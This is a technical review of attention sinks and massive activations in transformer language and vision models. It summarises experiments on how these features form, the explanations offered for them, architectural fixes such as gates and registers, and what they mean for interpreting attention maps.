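Gu and colleagues replaced pictures of attention with a number. For a text of $T$ tokens, let $A_{i,1}^{l,h}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives the first token in head $h$ of layer $l$. They average this weight over the text and count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_1^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\alpha_1^{l,h} > \epsilon\right].$$

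Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result, the sink ratio, is a share of heads, not of attention. Gu and colleagues use $T = 64$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$. This threshold is well above the average of about 0.07 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens. Even that average is raised by the earliest tokens, since the first can attend only to itself and the next few have few others to attend to.

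The table gives their sink ratios for four models on three kinds of input.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column come from the position encoding. Mistral and Llama don't add position embeddings to the token embeddings. If every token in the text is the same, attention averages identical values, so every position ends up with the same vector and all of them are equally good sinks. GPT-2 adds a different position embedding to each token, so its first token stays distinct. If researchers had tested these models only on repeated tokens, they would have concluded that sinks were a quirk of GPT-2.

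Gu and colleagues also found sinks in Meta's OPT models and throughout the Pythia family, down to a version with 14 million parameters. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, made little difference in most cases. For Llama 2 7B, the ratio was 92.5% before tuning and 92.9% after.

The ratio depends on the threshold. Barbero and colleagues set it at 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family and found ratios of 46.0% in the 8B model, 73.5% in the 70B and 78.3% in the 405B. The 46% for Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't conflict with the 99% for Llama 3 8B. Ratios from different papers are comparable only if they use the same threshold and text length.

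Attention sinks occur in many models, but they need not form the same way in each. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks in GPT-2-style models, which have learned query biases and a position table, to a particular circuit. Other models can lack any one of that circuit's components and still have sinks, so the circuit does not explain how sinks form in general.

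### When sinks appear in training

To find out when sinks form, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models from scratch, with about 60 million parameters excluding the embedding and output tables. In their standard run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and by the end 18.2% of heads had one. Sinks did not form with too little training data, and a smaller learning rate delayed them.

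Gu and colleagues used rotary position encoding in their standard run. The ratio was 33.1% when they replaced it with a learned table like GPT-2's, and 20.4% when they used no position encoding. It was 13.5% in a model that normalized after each addition, as BERT does. Sinks formed in all of these models, so GPT-2's position table cannot be the general cause.

Some changes to the training data moved the sink. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every sequence with random ones, the sink usually formed on the second token instead of the first. When they put a fixed token in the second or third position of every sequence, the sink formed there. Barbero and colleagues also found that sinks depended on the training data, using models of about 120 million parameters. When every training sequence began with the same beginning-of-text token, 90.8% of heads had a sink on it. Removing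 that token from the model's input lowered the share to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained without the token, 65% of heads had a sink on whatever token came first.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) repeated such experiments with 7B models. The share of heads with a sink was 46.0% after 100 billion training tokens and 63.3% after 200 billion. Of the architectural settings they varied, head width had the largest effect. The share was 4.1% with heads of width 8 and 46.0% with heads of width 128, though the narrower heads also gave a worse perplexity (11.3 against 10.1). Gu and colleagues had reported that head design does not affect whether sinks emerge, but it can still affect how common they are. Because the share varies with these settings, its value in a small retrained model is a poor estimate of its value in a large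 released one.

Sinks often occur with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Sun and colleagues trained models that kept the sinks but largely lost the massive activations, as did Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*.

### Doing nothing by default

The best-supported explanation, as in the worked example, is that a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing when it has no useful information to move. Barbero and colleagues found a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe and to the beginning-of-text token otherwise. The head's value vector is shortest for the beginning-of-text token and longest for the apostrophe.

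Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by training models in which each head could also attend to an extra key whose value vector was fixed at zero. If heads attend to the first token only because it contributes little, they should attend to the extra key instead. In the resulting model, 73.3% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, with no loss in performance (3.72 against 3.73). When the researchers fixed the extra value at a long vector, the sink moved back to the first token in many heads. This is strong evidence because changing how much the sink contributes moved the attention as the explanation predicts.

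*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of the claim for an artificial task. Each input starts with a beginning-of-text token and contains one trigger token later on. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the token vectors so far except the first, and at every other position it has to output zero. Ran-Milo shows that a one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position other than the trigger.

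The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives some ordinary token a substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. The output can be close to zero only if the model maps that token's vector to a value close to zero. But the model uses the same value to compute the average at the trigger. Two inputs that differ only in this token would then give almost the same output there, although the correct answers differ.

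For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink by using ReLU attention, in which negative scores become zero and the weights need not add up to 1. The task resembles what the apostrophe head does, but nobody has shown that real heads must solve tasks of exactly this form. The theorem therefore shows why sinks are useful, but it doesn't prove that any particular sink in Llama or GPT-2 is necessary.

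### Limiting how information mixes

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are generally useful because they limit over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information from different tokens, and over-mixing occurs when, after many layers, the tokens' vectors become too similar to carry distinct information. If most attention weight goes to a first token with a short value vector, the other tokens mix less.

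They derive a bound on how much a small change in token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

The left side is the sensitivity of token $j$'s final vector to token $i$'s starting vector, and $C$ limits how much one layer can magnify a change. A path is a sequence of tokens, one per layer, through which the change can travel. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the attention weight on one step, summed over heads, plus a term for the part of the vector that the residual stream carries forward. A path with two steps between different tokens contributes 0.09 if each step has a weight of 0.3, but only 0.0001 if a sink reduces each weight to 0.01. The bound limits how far a change can spread when sinks are strong, but without sinks, changes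 may not spread as far as the bound allows.

To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors of the other tokens changed. The change spread much more when they removed the beginning-of-text token. However, their training runs show that a model can fail badly without a first token that was always present in training. If Gemma depends on its beginning-of-text token in the same way, the larger spread could result from running the model outside its training conditions.

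The explanation also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction, although Gu and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only in the Pythia family. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained models on the same total number of tokens but in sequences of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token sequences had practically no sinks, and the sink ratio rose with sequence length. The models had similar validation losses.

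### Favouring nearby tokens

Sun and colleagues explain the effect of length differently. They argue that sinks adjust how much each head contributes and bias some heads towards short-range dependencies, such as the structure within a sentence.

A sink cannot favour nearby tokens by shifting weight to them from distant tokens within a head. Under softmax, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so a sink reduces the weights of all other tokens by the same factor and can only reduce the head's output as a whole. It could still favour nearby tokens if the head's scores are high only for them, because the head would then contribute little at positions without a nearby match. On this reading, the bias towards nearby tokens is a special case of heads doing nothing by default.

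All three explanations predict more sinks in longer texts, which contain more irrelevant tokens for a head to ignore, more tokens to mix, and more distant tokens to compete with nearby ones. The sequence-length experiments therefore can't distinguish between them. The explanations are also compatible with each other, and it is easier to test whether heads need a way to reduce their output than why reducing it helps.

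### Training models without sinks

If sinks exist because softmax weights must add up to 1, removing this constraint should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Their 60-million-parameter model then had almost no sinks and a slightly better loss. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, the sinks came back, which suggests that sinks come from the normalization rather than from the exponential function in softmax. At 1 billion parameters, the model without normalization had a slightly worse loss than the softmax model (3.10 against 3.07).

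Another method keeps softmax but gives the head a separate way to reduce its output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output $Y$ of the attention heads by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $X$ holds the normalized vectors that enter the layer, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the "Yesterday it rained" example, a gate of 0.02 would turn the output $(1,1)$ into $(0.02,0.02)$ without any sink.

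Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, trained more than 30 variants. Their main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. The table shows their results beside those of Gu and colleagues. The sink measure is the sink ratio for Gu and colleagues and the average share of attention on the first token for Qiu and colleagues. The last column gives validation loss for Gu and colleagues and perplexity for Qiu and colleagues, and lower is better for both.

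| Source | Change | Sink measure, before → after | Loss or perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 60M | sigmoid attention, weights not normalized | 18.2% → 0.4% | 3.73 → 3.70 |
| Gu and colleagues, 60M | sigmoid attention, weights normalized | 18.2% → 30.2% | 3.73 → 3.74 |
| Gu and colleagues, 1B | sigmoid attention, weights not normalized | 45.1% → 2.5% | 3.07 → 3.10 |
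| Qiu and colleagues, 15B | gate on each head's output | 46.7% → 4.8% | 6.03 → 5.76 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 15B | gate on the values before averaging | 46.7% → 29.7% | 6.03 → 5.82 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 15B | gate that ignores the input | 46.7% → 36.4% | 6.03 → 5.92 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 15B | gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 46.7% → 45.1% | 6.03 → 5.90 |

The last two rows are the best controls. A gate that ignores the input can't respond to whether the current token has anything to fetch, and a gate that never goes below 0.5 can't silence a head. Neither gate removes the sinks. Sinks nearly disappear only when the gate can close separately for each head and each token, as the do-nothing explanation predicts. Sun and colleagues found the same in their 7B models, where gates that depended on the current vector removed sinks with little increase in perplexity, while gates that depended only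 on position or on the token's embedding did not remove them.

The model with a gate on each head's output scored 60.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 58.8 for the model without one. Qiu and colleagues enlarged the model in other ways, sometimes adding more parameters than the gates did, but perplexity improved much less. The gates also improved perplexity when the sinks remained (bottom rows), so most of the gain probably does not come from the absence of sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra nonlinear step between two matrix multiplications.

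Barbero and colleagues argue that models need sinks to learn to use long texts well, so long texts are a harder test for models without them. On RULER, a test of long-context tasks, a gated 1.7B model and its ungated counterpart scored 79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the longest sequences used in training. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the rotary encoding, and the gated model scored 58.8 while the ungated one scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the adjustment, but they have no rigorous explanation.

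So sinks are not necessary for long texts in general, at least up to this scale. A weaker form of the over-mixing account could still hold, since closing a gate also reduces mixing. On that view, a deep model needs some way to control how much its heads contribute, and softmax models without gates use a sink for this.

The title of Ran-Milo's paper describes sinks as provably necessary, but the theorem covers only models with softmax attention and no gates, so it is consistent with these experiments. In a footnote, Ran-Milo states this limit and adds that sinks do not appear in gated attention or in models based on Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text.

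Gu and colleagues surveyed models from several companies, of very different sizes and with different data, tokenizers and position encodings, and found sinks in all of them. But all of these models used softmax attention, so sinks are a property of models with that component, and they look universal only because it is so common. Surveying more such models could not have shown whether sinks depend on softmax. That required training new models with the softmax changed.

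### What sinks do to readings of attention maps

An attention map shows the weight that each token gives to every other token in a head. The head's output depends on both the weights and the values, and a sink combines a large weight with a short value vector. In the worked example, the first token, "Yesterday", receives 98.7% of the attention and contributes nothing to the output. Clark and colleagues called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight shows how much one word counts in computing the next vector of another, but reading the map this way would wrongly suggest that "Yesterday" mattered most to the processing of "rained".

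Averaging attention over heads makes this problem worse. In the ungated model of Qiu and colleagues, 46.7% of attention goes to the first token on average, and in one layer 83%. Explanations that add up attention weights across such a model will heavily credit the first word or the beginning-of-text token on almost any text. Multiplying each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector removes much of this error, because the product measures how much a token adds to the output.

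Deleting the sink from the map and rescaling the remaining weights creates a different error. In the example, the weights 0.007 and 0.007 would become 0.5 and 0.5, and an inactive head would appear to divide its attention evenly between "it" and "rained". Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's special tokens when they tested which word each head attends to most, which made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. This was reasonable because they wanted to know which word a head prefers, but it does not show whether the head is doing anything with that word on a given input.

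Heavy attention to a sink usually means that the head is inactive on the current text. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Guo and colleagues (2024), who found a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. A researcher who used only Wikipedia text would wrongly conclude that this head does nothing.

Attention maps in gated models contain hardly any sinks, so every head can look active, even one whose gate removes nearly all of its output. The gates in the main model of Qiu and colleagues had an average value of only 0.12. To interpret attention in these models, researchers have to look at the gate values as well as the attention weights.

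## Massive activations

Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. They mostly occur at the tokens that act as attention sinks, and the first detailed study of them presented them as the reason attention gathers there. Later experiments showed that the two phenomena can occur separately, and that removing the extreme values makes some models collapse but hardly changes others.

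### Discovery

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. For a short sentence, each layer of Llama 2 7B outputs about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. The table shows where the paper reports massive activations in three models, including Mixtral, which is made by the company Mistral.

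| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | the first token, and the first period or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | the first token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

The coordinate numbers apply only to one trained model. Shuffling the coordinates of the residual stream, together with the matching weights, gives a network that computes the same thing, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 1415 to be special in another model. The tokens where massive activations appear also differ between models, even between two sizes of Llama 2.

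In Llama 2 7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. To test whether the model needs these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The 7B model's perplexity became too large to represent, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. In the 13B model, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm.

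When they instead replaced the massive activations with their averages over many texts, the 7B model's perplexity stayed at 5.47 and its accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore needs large values there, but those values carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, meaning constants that the model adds for every input. They also found that attention concentrates on the affected tokens from the next layer onwards, and these tokens add nearly the same vector to every other token.

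### How the value enters and leaves

Two years later, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a different group) traced how massive activations arise. It counts attention and feed-forward layers as separate blocks, so Llama 2 7B has 64. Block 4, the feed-forward part of the second layer, adds the extreme values to the residual stream, and block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds the values, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

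The values stay large between the early and late blocks because nothing rescales the residual stream in these pre-norm models, and the blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected coordinates. If an early block adds 2,600 to a coordinate and the next fifty blocks add a few units each, the coordinate stays near 2,600 until a late block adds about −2,600.

The feed-forward layer can produce such a large number in one step because it multiplies two versions of its input. With $h$ as the normalized vector of a token, the SwiGLU layer in Llama and Qwen computes

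$$y = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}h)\right).$$

The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, returns nearly $x$ for large positive inputs and nearly 0 for large negative ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that SiLU hardly changes the vectors of the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, so they dropped it from the formula. Each output coordinate $k$ is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, or $h^{T}S_k h$ for a symmetric matrix $S_k$ built from the three weight matrices.

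In the coordinates that develop massive activations, $S_k$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far larger than the others. Let $s$ be the matching eigenvector, with length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $s$ and $h$. If we ignore the learned scale factors, RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

Suppose $d = 4{,}096$, so that $h$ has length 64, and $\lambda_k = 1$. A vector with no particular relation to $s$ typically has a cosine of about $1/64$ with it, which gives $s\cdot h \approx 1$ and an output of about 1. A token whose vector has a cosine of $1/2$ with $s$, 32 times as large, gives $s\cdot h = 32$ and an output of 1,024.

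The vector $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so they become extreme together, and the ratio between two of them, $\lambda_a/\lambda_b$, hardly changes from one token to the next.

### Why the first token triggers it

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary token of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position. Between 98.40% (Qwen2.5) and 99.93% (Qwen3) of the tokens developed massive activations there. The same tokens rarely developed them later in a text, so the cause is the token's position rather than its meaning.

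The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer multiplies its vector by the same matrix in every text. Training can adjust this matrix until it turns almost any first token towards $s$. Later tokens receive a mixture of other tokens' values, which changes with the text. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through nearly the same transformation as a first token.

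Most of the exceptions are rare characters from the scripts of low-resource languages. Like many glitch tokens, they have embeddings still close to their random starting values, and the fixed matrix does not turn these vectors towards $s$.

### How normalization makes different tokens alike

Since one extreme entry makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, tokens with massive activations reach the attention layers as nearly identical vectors. Take two tokens with the vectors

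$$a = (1, 2, -1, 3), \qquad b = (1, -3, 2, 1).$$

Their cosine similarity is $-4/15 \approx -0.27$, so they point in quite different directions. Now replace the first coordinate of both with 1,000. The root mean square of each vector is then about 500, and with all learned scale factors equal to 1, RMSNorm returns

$$a' \approx (2.000,\ 0.004,\ -0.002,\ 0.006), \qquad b' \approx (2.000,\ -0.006,\ 0.004,\ 0.002).$$

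The similarity is now above 0.9999. The three coordinates that distinguished the tokens remain but are too small to have much effect on the next layer. Real models have two or more extreme coordinates, but the ratio between them is nearly fixed, so the normalized vectors are still similar. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 between different affected tokens after the early block, although the tokens had differed before it.

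A head computes a token's key from this normalized vector, so an affected token has nearly the same key in every text. Training can then align other tokens' queries with this key, which gives the head a sink. This is a convenient way to build a sink, but there are others.

### Sinks without massive activations

To test the connection, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio is again the share of heads with a sink.

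| Change to the recipe | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (pre-norm baseline) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| the same, with input normalization for queries and keys only | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| GELU feed-forward layers without gates | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
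| attention layers in place of feed-forward layers | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| no weight decay (baseline: 0.1) | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

An extra normalization after each block limits how much one block can add to the residual stream, so the largest value falls to about a seventh while the sink ratio hardly moves. That value, 520, could still be large enough to make the key constant, so the DynamicTanh model is a better test. DynamicTanh applies a scaled tanh function to each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. With a scale of 1, the two example vectors with 1,000 in the first coordinate become about $(1, 0.96, -0.76, 1.00)$ and $(1, -1.00, 0.96, 0.76)$, and their similarity is only 0.02. A huge value can no longer make the key constant, yet this model has more sinks than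 the baseline and about the same perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that it still uses the first token as a fixed reference point, by other means.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. DynamicTanh reduced the largest activation from 1,416 to 47, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less than before. The two studies used different model sizes and data, so the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual training run.

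For the model in the last row of the table, the loss counted only positions from 1,024 onwards. Its largest activation was ten times the baseline value, but few heads had a sink, so large activations do not guarantee sinks either.

In ordinary pre-norm models, though, massive activations probably do help sinks form. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

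SwiGLU is an efficient way to produce massive activations but not their root cause. GELU layers, the ungated kind that GPT-2 uses, produce almost the same extreme values. Attention layers alone produce smaller ones, which build up gradually over several layers.

Weight decay keeps the values down in these experiments. Without it, the largest activation roughly tripled, while the sink ratio and perplexity worsened. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that growth beyond a certain point adds little, because the normalized vector is already almost constant. In the four-coordinate example, raising 1,000 to 10,000 would change the similarity only in the fifth decimal place.

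*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a transformer with two residual streams, one that layers can overwrite and one that they can only add to. The idea was that massive activations might be a workaround for storing constant information in a stream not designed for it, but splitting the stream did not remove them. Despite the title, this is evidence only about that change, since changes to the normalization do remove massive activations.

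### Models that break the pattern

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and 13B and concluded that massive activations are indispensable. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a much wider range of models, using inputs that start with a beginning-of-text token. They set the massive activations to zero at the layer where these first appear and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero |
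|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.76 | no massive activations found |

Removing the massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1% in GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2. Gemma 2 2B gets much worse without them and Gemma 2 9B only slightly worse, so a model's developer and general design don't determine how much it depends on them. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models depend on them. Models in which the values rise suddenly, stay constant and fall suddenly tend to lose more performance, but the pattern is weak, and Gemma 7B gets much worse without following it.

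Replacing the values with their averages hardly changed perplexity in any of these models. For Llama 2 and Mistral, this confirms that the values act as constants. It is little evidence of that for GPT-2, because setting the values to zero does no harm in that model either.

The proposed method of removing massive activations also turned out to work less widely. Sun, Chen and colleagues had trained a small GPT-2 model in which every head had an extra learned key and value, so that the model would not need to use a token of the text as its bias. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard one at the end of training. Owen and colleagues reproduced the disappearance in GPT-2, but their model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. In their 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the extra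 key and value did not remove the massive activations, and the largest value was 1,512, compared with 1,416 without them. The original account had combined evidence from Llama 2 that the values matter with evidence from GPT-2 of how to remove them, and neither finding holds in the other model.

Owen and colleagues removed the massive activations from the Llama model by combining the extra key and value with a method that rescales the weights during training. The largest activation fell to 158, and average accuracy on their test tasks was 52.0%, compared with 50.3% for the baseline. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens.

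Whether and where massive activations appear can depend on a single token at the start of the input. Gemma 7B and both Gemma 2 models have them only when the text starts with the beginning-of-text token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), massive activations in Mistral 7B appear at the first period when this token is missing and move to the start of the text when it is added. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests without a beginning-of-text token. A researcher who had tested Gemma 2 the same way would have concluded that it has no massive activations.

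Two Gemma 3 models and Falcon 7B also have massive activations at words with a clear meaning, such as "polished" and "cold", which contradicts the idea that they occur only at tokens with little meaning.

Gemma 3 is also a problem for the normalization result. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models normalize both before and after each block, the change that cut the largest value to 520 in the retrained 7B model. But some activations in Gemma 3 exceed 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit number format in which many people run language models, and the model returns invalid numbers in that format. Owen and colleagues cite an analysis that traces this to very large values produced by the normalization at the output of the layers. One possible reason is that the learned scale factors of a normalization layer can grow, so normalizing a block's output does not strictly limit its size. The experiment by Sun,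 Canziani and colleagues is still good evidence that sinks don't need massive activations, but it is weaker evidence that a second normalization prevents massive activations in every training recipe.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Every patch can attend to every other, so the explanation based on the first token does not apply. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined three vision transformers and found massive activations in OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 but not in Meta's MAE. In CLIP and DINOv2, the massive activations appeared at the same coordinates in every image, but the affected patches varied. MAE instead had one outlier dimension, a coordinate with large values at every token. All three models have the same shape, so the difference between MAE and the other two must come from how they were trained.

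In CLIP, the intervention gave the same result as in Llama 2. Accuracy at recognizing objects fell considerably when Sun, Chen and colleagues set the two largest values to zero, but hardly changed when they replaced them with their averages.

Darcet and colleagues had described a related effect in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). Some patch vectors in DINOv2 are unusually long, which makes the attention maps messy. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), these patches make up about 2% of the total and lie mostly in uniform background areas. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports that some vectors in DINOv2 are longer than 150, while all vectors in its predecessor, DINO, are shorter than 100. When Darcet and colleagues retrained the models with a few extra tokens that belong to no part of the image, called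 registers, the long patch vectors disappeared. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that scaling the model up to 7 billion parameters also produced long patch vectors, and that four registers removed them.

Researchers disagree about what registers do. Darcet and colleagues proposed that they collect information about the whole image. In support of this, they found that a classifier recognized the image better from a long patch vector than from an ordinary one. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information about the particular image. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, stayed at 87.0%, and the accuracy of the three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Both results can hold, since a vector may contain information that the model does not need for its final answer.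 The replacement test is stronger evidence about what the model uses, although it covers only image recognition.

In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations moved from the patches to one of the four registers, much as they move from the first period to the beginning-of-text token in Mistral 7B.

The long patch vectors can be removed without retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) finds the neurons that create them in a trained model and edits their activations so that an extra token can take their place. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers by this definition, even if its vectors are all of similar length, so only the behavior of these tokens can show whether a model has the effect.

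### Rival accounts of the trigger

Several papers from 2026 dispute parts of the amplifier account. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption that SiLU hardly changes the vectors of the affected tokens, and found that it approximately held in only one of six models. They argue that a single input coordinate controls the effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894. Its value at the input to the feed-forward layer is 8.8 for the first token in their example and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the other tokens.

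To test this, Mao and colleagues fed the layer random vectors unrelated to any text. The layer produced massive activations when they moved the largest random value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. Their derivation shows that if the value $x$ of one coordinate becomes very large, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ determines almost all of that vector, and this column has a few extreme entries.

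The two accounts are similar. In both, the output grows with the square of the input, and if the vector $s$ points almost exactly along one coordinate axis, alignment with $s$ means having a large value in that coordinate. The derivation by Mao and colleagues is more general because it only requires SiLU to pass the few products that matter. The coordinate is again specific to each model, and in some models the value that triggers the effect is large and negative rather than positive.

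In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B. They argue that RMSNorm's learned scale factors and the feed-forward weights produce the massive activation together. At that layer, the first token's vector is concentrated in the coordinates with the largest scale factors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had folded the scale factors into the feed-forward weights, which is mathematically equivalent, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about how the computation is written. But the single-layer claim is too broad. In Qwen2.5 7B, two blocks in different layers add the massive values, and in Phi-2 and OPT the values build up gradually over many layers.

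### Why training produces such large values

The amplifier describes how a finished model makes massive activations. It does not explain why training would favour them, since normalization removes the size of the vector before any layer uses it. Chen and colleagues look for the reason in the gradients. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, then the value vector of token $s$ receives the gradient

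$$\nabla_{v_s}L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t.$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token an attention weight of 0.5, its value vector receives the sum of half of each of their gradients. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token is typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Backpropagating through RMSNorm shrinks the gradient roughly in proportion to the size of the input vector. A massive activation makes that vector large, so less of the excess gradient reaches the earlier layers.

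They tested this by training models with V-scale, which shrinks short value vectors and weakens the gradients that flow back through them. Because V-scale also changes the model's ordinary computation, they trained a control model in which only the gradients changed. In both cases the activations of the first token became much smaller, and the sinks remained. The control is strong evidence that gradients contribute to massive activations, at least in Llama-like models with up to 1 billion parameters. The retrained 7B model, with a sink ratio of 13.0% and a largest activation of 38,470, is harder to explain this way, because fewer sinks should mean less gradient to absorb.

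*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also objects that the gradient account gives a minimum size for the activation but no reason for it to stop growing or to shrink, so it does not predict that massive activations peak and then decline during training. The results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit such a decline, since the largest activation was 3,818 after 100 billion training tokens and 1,848 after 200 billion. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* places the origin in the optimizer and attributes the growth to weight decay. This seems to conflict with the much larger activations in the model retrained without weight decay. Weight decay could speed up growth early in training and also limit the final size, but testing this would require measurements throughout training, with and without weight decay.

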